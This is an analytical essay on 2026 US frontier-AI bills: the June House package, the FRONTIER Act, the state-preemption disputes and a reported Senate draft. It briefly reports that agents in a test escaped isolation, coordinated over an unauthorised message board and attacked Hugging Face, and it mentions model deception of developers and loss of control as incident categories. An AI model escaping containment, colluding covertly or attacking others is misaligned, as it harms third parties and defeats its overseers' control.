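While the chip bills headed for the defence bill, two House members were trying to pass testing and reporting requirements for commercial AI models in a separate package. On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had defended the 2025 freeze on state AI laws, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) as a discussion draft, which members release for comment before they introduce a bill. The draft combined rules for frontier developers with measures on jobs, education, research, shared computing and cybersecurity, and a three-year ban on state laws about AI development. Seven weeks later, the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced a revised version of the safety rules as a separate bill, the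 FRONTIER Act.

### How much of the package concerned safety

The draft ran to 269 pages. The counts below are to the nearest page.

| Part of the draft | Pages | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Title page and table of contents | 3 | – |
| Title I, frontier AI governance | 88 | Safety rules, the ban on state laws, penalties for fraud that uses AI, a study of government pressure on AI companies over speech |
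| Title II, workforce | 85 | AI teaching in schools, scholarships, job forecasts, notices of layoffs caused by AI |
| Title III, cybersecurity | 19 | Renewal of a 2015 law on sharing threat information, help for people who maintain open-source software |
| Title IV, research and international cooperation | 74 | Test facilities, shared computing for researchers, public data, liquid cooling |

The safety sections come first in Title I and fill about 71 pages, or 26 percent of the draft. Counting only the two sections that put duties on frontier developers gives 37 pages, or 14 percent. Adding the test facilities and software security measures in the later titles to the 71 pages gives 83 pages, or 31 percent.

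Some of the 71 pages partly serve industrial policy. About 19 of them would have written the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law, and its first listed purpose is to keep the United States ahead in AI research and evaluation. Its director would have reported every year on energy and chip shortages that might justify new laws or "deregulation".

However, a provision's length is a poor guide to its importance. The ban on state laws, which drew most of the opposition, takes up less than three pages, while a study of liquid cooling for data centres takes up nearly nine.

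Some safety measures appeared in the industrial titles. Large developers whose models were good at cybersecurity or programming would have had to give the maintainers of critical open-source software access to those models, so that the maintainers could look for flaws. The shared computing programme would have reserved a "significant percentage" of its capacity for research on AI safety and security or other public-interest subjects. Senators had endorsed a similar programme in their 2024 roadmap, but Congress had never passed it. As with California's CalCompute, money for the 2026 programme was uncertain, because its funding section let it accept private donations but authorised no public sum.

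Nothing in the package was already moving through Congress, so it was not a vehicle like the CHIPS Act or the defence bill. Its sponsors were ordinary members who could not schedule a vote, and other members felt they had to pass few of its industrial provisions that year. The nearest exception was the proposed extension to 2035 of the 2015 cybersecurity law, which lets companies share information about threats without antitrust liability. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that political objections to the agency in charge had helped to hold up a long renewal. Including the extension could have led those opponents to oppose the package too.

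### What developers would have had to do

The draft covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in California's SB 53. The rules applied to a developer of such a model if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue the previous year, and the heavier rules applied above $500 million.

The draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a model that did one of these things:

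- gave help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that was not publicly available;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

Much of this follows SB 53, but *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, points out that the state laws, unlike the draft, require the harm to come from a single incident. A model that stole small sums from millions of people could therefore have met the federal definition once the total passed $1 billion.

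Large developers would have had to publish a safety framework explaining how they identify catastrophic risks and decide whether to release a model or use it internally. All covered developers would have had to publish a report with each new model and tell the Center about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident put lives at imminent risk, they would have had 24 hours to alert law enforcement.

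The draft counted the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident even if the thieves had done nothing with them and no one was hurt. SB 53, by contrast, requires a report only after a death or injury. The draft also counted any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures". Users regularly get around chatbots' safeguards, so a literal reading might have produced far more reports than the Center could use.

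The audits went further than anything in SB 53. The Center would have licensed independent verification organisations, and each large developer would have had to hire one for an audit every six months. The auditor would have checked whether the developer followed its own framework and whether the framework was good enough. The standard was that a model's expected benefits should outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both, a judgement SB 53 largely leaves to the company.

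No accepted method exists for weighing a benefit such as faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic, so two competent auditors could have reached opposite conclusions about the same model. The draft also penalized developers for failing to hire an auditor, refusing it access, or filing misleading reports or none at all, but not for leaving a risk in place after the auditor had called it unacceptable. A developer would only have had to describe what action, "if any", it had taken in response. The Center could have passed the findings to the attorney general or recommended new laws to Congress, but it would have had no power to stop a release.

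The maximum fine was $1 million per violation, and each day counted as a new violation. A company just above the $500 million annual revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day, so a long breach could in theory have cost it most of its revenue. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the draft may still have been milder than the state laws in one way, because it seems to cap a continuing violation at $1 million a day, while the state laws may allow several fines for the same day. New York and Illinois also allow up to $3 million for repeat violations.

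The draft's timing favoured developers. The ban on state laws would have applied for three years from enactment. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor could have started up to a year later, and would have expired on the same day as the ban. For most of the first year, California could not have enforced its own framework rule, and developers might not yet have had a federal one to follow. They would still have had to publish reports on new models from the start.

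### Who objected to what

The ban covered any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It didn't cover general laws or laws about what happens once a model is in use, so it was much narrower than the 2025 freeze. It still drew more objections than any other part of the package.

| Who | What they objected to |
|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety group | The ban on state laws, which its president, Brad Carson, called a "generational mistake" |
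| Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group | The ban, although it liked the audits and the focus on catastrophic risk |
| Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican | Federal preemption, which he called a "non-starter" |
| Tech Oversight Project, a critic of large technology companies | The ban, and the companies' power to shape enforcement through the courts |
| Leaders of the teachers' union AFT and the flight attendants' union | The whole bill, as a giveaway to the AI industry |
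| Public Citizen, a consumer group | The lack of federal staff to enforce the rules |
| NetChoice, a technology trade association | The audits and data sharing, which it thought could expose trade secrets |

Roll Call reported the two safety groups' positions, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported the other positions. Americans for Responsible Innovation had also started advertising in Massachusetts to urge Trahan to oppose a ban on state laws.

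The Tech Oversight Project's director, Sacha Haworth, said the bill gave away state laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection "for nothing in return". That is too strong, since the draft explicitly kept most such laws and added federal audits that California lacks. But it was unclear exactly which laws the draft kept. In an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a rule about how companies offer a chatbot to the public would probably have survived, while a rule that required them to train it differently might not have.

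The Examiner also reported that the draft would not override several recent state laws, including Illinois' frontier bill. The report is probably wrong about the Illinois bill. According to Roll Call, an explanatory document from Trahan's own office listed the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois among those Congress would "federalize". The draft's definition of development also included a company's decision before release on whether a model met safety thresholds, which is what those laws regulate.

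No critic in either article objected to the research, shared computing or cybersecurity parts, but those parts didn't win any of the critics over. The two unions are the best test of this because the draft had 85 pages on workers and education, including awards for developing AI teaching in schools and a duty on employers to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff. The teachers' union still opposed the whole bill. These measures mostly offered information, training and studies, which the unions may have thought didn't make up for losing state laws that protected their members.

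### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and the same four colleagues introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on July 23. It is 74 pages long and leaves out the larger package's workforce, research and cybersecurity titles. The sponsors' press release, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026), describes the bill as developed within the framework of that package but does not explain why they separated the two. The Democrat Suhas Subramanyam gave a likely reason when he called for a bill that could "actually pass this Congress".

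| | June draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years |
| Very large developer | No such category | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent over three years |
| Check that a company follows its framework | Every six months, by a licensed auditor | Every year, by an outside auditor without a licence |
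| Check that the framework is good enough | Every six months, for all large developers | At least every six months, for very large developers only |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Deception of a developer by its own model | Not listed as an incident | An incident if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| Registration | None | Yearly statement naming the company's main owners |
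| Emergency power over models | None | The commerce secretary can suspend or restrict a model |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees and contractors | Dropped |
| Federal body | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with $100 million a year authorised | New under secretary for AI security, with no sum authorised |
| State laws | No rules on developing any AI model | No new duties on developers in three subjects |
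| Expiry | Most safety rules and the ban on state laws end after three years | None |

Several changes brought the bill closer to the stricter state laws. New York and Illinois already required companies to report incidents within 72 hours and to file information about their owners. The provision on reporting deceptive models also comes from state law.

The largest addition was the emergency power. If a licensed assessor finds an imminent danger, such as a model that gives detailed help with a biological weapon despite the developer's safeguards, the assessor must alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can then issue a provisional order to suspend the model, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. The order lasts at most 45 days, and can lapse sooner if the developer asks for a hearing and the secretary rules on it quickly. A final order, which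 requires a written finding from the secretary, lasts 90 days and can be renewed. A company that disobeys faces fines of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully disobeys faces up to ten years in prison.

California had dropped its own ban on releasing unsafe models when SB 53 replaced SB 1047. Unlike that ban, the federal power requires an imminent danger, but it can also stop a company from training a model or using it internally.

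The section would also protect companies, because any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only under this section. A month earlier, the Commerce Department had taken Anthropic's models offline by imposing export controls. The bill would make it harder to take similar action on the ground of catastrophic risk, but it might not prevent an order that officials justified on other national security grounds.

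The June draft would have exempted a company with $400 million in revenue from the heavier duties even if it was spending several billion dollars on new models. The FRONTIER Act's new size thresholds would cover that company. But a company also needs more than $50 million in revenue over three years to count as large, so a well-funded laboratory that sold nothing and used its models only internally would avoid the framework and audit duties. The under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if better methods let a company train an equally dangerous model with less computing power, only Congress could bring that model under the rules.

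The bill's preemption clause is narrower than the June draft's but permanent. It covers the disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. States could apparently still make developers liable for disasters, because the clause doesn't mention liability. They could also keep their whistleblower laws, which partly makes up for the loss of the federal protection, although California's law excludes contractors such as outside testers. California's separate law on training-data summaries, which the June draft would have overridden, would probably survive, because the clause covers disclosures only if they relate to catastrophic risk.

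The clause bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three subjects, but the bill does not define "new". A state could argue that duties already in force under laws such as SB 53 still apply. The sponsors probably did not intend this, because they wanted a uniform national standard, but a court might have to decide.

The sponsors therefore separated safety from research and jobs, but not from preemption. Sparing developers from state rules is industrial policy as defined here, so the FRONTIER Act is still a bundle. It is also a much more direct bargain than the June package, because the companies that would have the new federal duties are the ones that would gain from the limits on the states.

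### Two committees and little movement

The House sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The June package would almost certainly have gone to more committees because it amended criminal law, labour law and a cybersecurity law, which normally belong to the committees on the judiciary, education and workforce, and homeland security. The chair of each extra committee can delay a bill, so separating the safety rules made procedural sense.

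By early September, LegiScan listed no action on the bill after its referral and no sponsors beyond the original six. Congress had been in recess for most of August, which partly explains the delay. On November 19, Trahan proposed revisions to the bill, less than two months before the end of the Congress, when any bill that has not become law lapses.

Other pieces of the AI agenda moved faster on their own. In June a House committee approved a separate bill to define the duties of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September the House passed the bill on data centres and electricity costs. Neither bill imposed testing duties on model developers. Their faster progress fits the pattern in earlier cases, where measures that required little of developers advanced more easily, but the electricity bill also benefited from voters' existing anger about the issue.

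### The Senate draft

In September, three senators were negotiating a bill that might have been stricter than either House text. Reuters described it from interviews with two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person close to the talks. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) summarised the terms. No text was public at the time, so the details could easily have changed.

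The bill would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government should have or who would run the safety tests.

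A duty of care is a different kind of rule from those in SB 53 and most of the FRONTIER Act. A company can publish a framework and file its reports on time and still build a dangerous product, but under a duty of care, the design itself could break the law. The reported version is closer to the vetoed SB 1047 than to the laws states have since adopted.

The negotiators were unusually powerful. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, controls the Senate's schedule, and Ted Cruz chairs the Commerce Committee. Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, said any agreement had to make developers work with government experts to test their models. Cruz's 2025 freeze had needed only a simple majority, but this bill would need sixty votes, so he now had to offer Democrats something. The need for Democratic votes probably explains his change of approach better than a new interest in catastrophic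 risk does, although he did write publicly about biological and nuclear threats.

Cruz had cancelled a committee markup planned before the August recess, saying that he wanted to focus on child safety legislation. This is rare direct evidence of one AI measure losing its place to another. The competing subject was child safety rather than chips, energy or the race with China, so safety advocates also compete for attention with causes outside industrial policy. Child safety has more influence over Republican votes than frontier risk does. Cruz said in September that the committee might hold a markup after all.

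### Whether events moved the agenda

The obvious alternative to a packaging explanation is that AI itself became more alarming in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, an incident close to a textbook focusing event. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times.

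| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Illinois legislators pass a frontier bill that requires outside audits |
| Start of June | President Trump signs an order on voluntary reviews of new frontier models |
| June 4 | Obernolte and Trahan publish the 269-page package |
| July | OpenAI discloses the break-in at Hugging Face |
| July 23 | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act |
| July 28 | More than 1,100 AI company employees publish an open letter on the pace of AI development |
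| September | Heads of leading AI companies call for a slower pace, and OpenAI calls for mandatory safety rules |
| September 11 | Reuters reports the Senate draft |
| November 3 | Congressional elections |
| November 19 | Trahan proposes revisions to the FRONTIER Act |

The break-in cannot have put frontier safety on the House agenda, because the June draft came before it and already contained audits, incident reports and a definition of lost control. State legislation is a better explanation for that draft, which closely follows the laws of California, New York and Illinois and came out shortly after Illinois legislators had passed their bill.

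The break-in probably did not prompt the FRONTIER Act either, although it helped the sponsors promote the bill. At the bill's introduction, the Republican Erin Houchin said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment "just this week", and Subramanyam called the situation "a four-alarm fire". But the bill's text is date-stamped July 22, and its section on emergency orders alone contains 16 pages of detailed procedure, which the drafters could hardly have written in a few days. They may have added or sharpened individual clauses after hearing the news.

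Under the bill, an incident like this one, in which agents escape from a test and attack another company, would very likely count as a "loss of control", and the developer would have to tell the government within 72 hours. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state laws generally require actual harm before an incident counts, so they might not require a developer to report a similar escape that injured nobody.

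No more House members had put their names to the bill by early September. This suggests that the break-in did not change many minds in the House and was not enough to start a rush of support. This evidence is weak because of the recess and because members can support a bill without sponsoring it.

Events are a stronger explanation in the Senate. The reported power to block releases came after the break-in, the employees' letter and two months of further news. But Cruz had scheduled the cancelled markup for before the August recess, so some work was already under way in July. The employees had asked the US government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, which is different from asking for audits or a duty of care. The company leaders' appeals and the Reuters report both date from September. The negotiations must have started before Reuters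 heard about them, so the appeals may have supported the talks but probably did not start them.

Elections can affect a bill by making members want something to show voters and by setting a deadline. The first effect was clear in the electricity bill, which Republicans in close races had pressed their leaders to schedule. There is no comparable sign that members demanded a vote on frontier safety before the November 3 election. Campaign money may have made compromise harder, since groups on both sides of AI regulation were spending heavily and Trahan faced advertisements at home over preemption. The deadline applied to all the bills, because any that had not passed would have to be reintroduced in the new Congress in January.

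Events and bargaining can also work together. By June, both sides had a reason to trade safety duties for limits on state laws, and the July incident may have allowed Democrats to demand more in return. The dates fit this account, but they would also fit if the Senate negotiators had wanted a strong bill all along. Comparing drafts from before and after July could distinguish these explanations.

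### The White House and the charge of protecting large firms

The White House wanted preemption but was much less interested in the duties that Democrats wanted in return. In its March framework, it asked Congress to override burdensome state laws and advised against creating a new federal regulator. The June order set up a voluntary system in which certain developers share models with the government before release, so that officials can check them for national security and cybersecurity risks.

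The FRONTIER Act conflicts with the March advice in substance. It would place an under secretary inside the Commerce Department rather than create a separate agency, but that official would still be a regulator, with the power to license assessors, register developers and write binding rules. The emergency power might appeal to the administration more, because it would belong to a cabinet member who answers to the president.

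In November Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed legislation of his own, with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture".

The charge is fairly weak against the FRONTIER Act, because rules that fall hardest on the largest firms are a poor way to keep small ones out. The most expensive duty, the continuous outside assessment, applies only to companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years. A start-up that trained a model above the computing threshold would mainly have to publish a report on it and disclose incidents. The Republican Scott Franklin defended the bill on these grounds, saying that it covered only a "handful" of companies.

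The preemption clause is more open to the charge. It would permanently protect those large firms from stricter state rules on audits and disclosure, while a future Congress or a reluctant commerce secretary could let the federal rules weaken. A company that expected lax enforcement could sensibly support the bill for the preemption alone.

OpenAI's own position changed considerably during the year. In an April paper on industrial policy, OpenAI asked for a public wealth fund, new social programmes and faster development of the electricity grid. In a September paper, it called for mandatory safety rules. These requests are compatible, because a company can want both cheap power and a national safety law. But the safety rules would impose a duty on OpenAI, whereas faster grid development would have helped it grow.

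The break-in is a straightforward explanation for the change, since OpenAI had just seen its own agents attack another company. A sceptic could reply that mandatory rules were becoming likely anyway, and that OpenAI would do better by helping to write them. OpenAI's earlier position partly supports the sceptic, because in early 2025 the company had already asked for a national framework to replace state laws, though a voluntary one. By September 2026 it had accepted that the framework should be mandatory. The best test of its motives would be whether it supported the same duties in a bill that left state laws in place.
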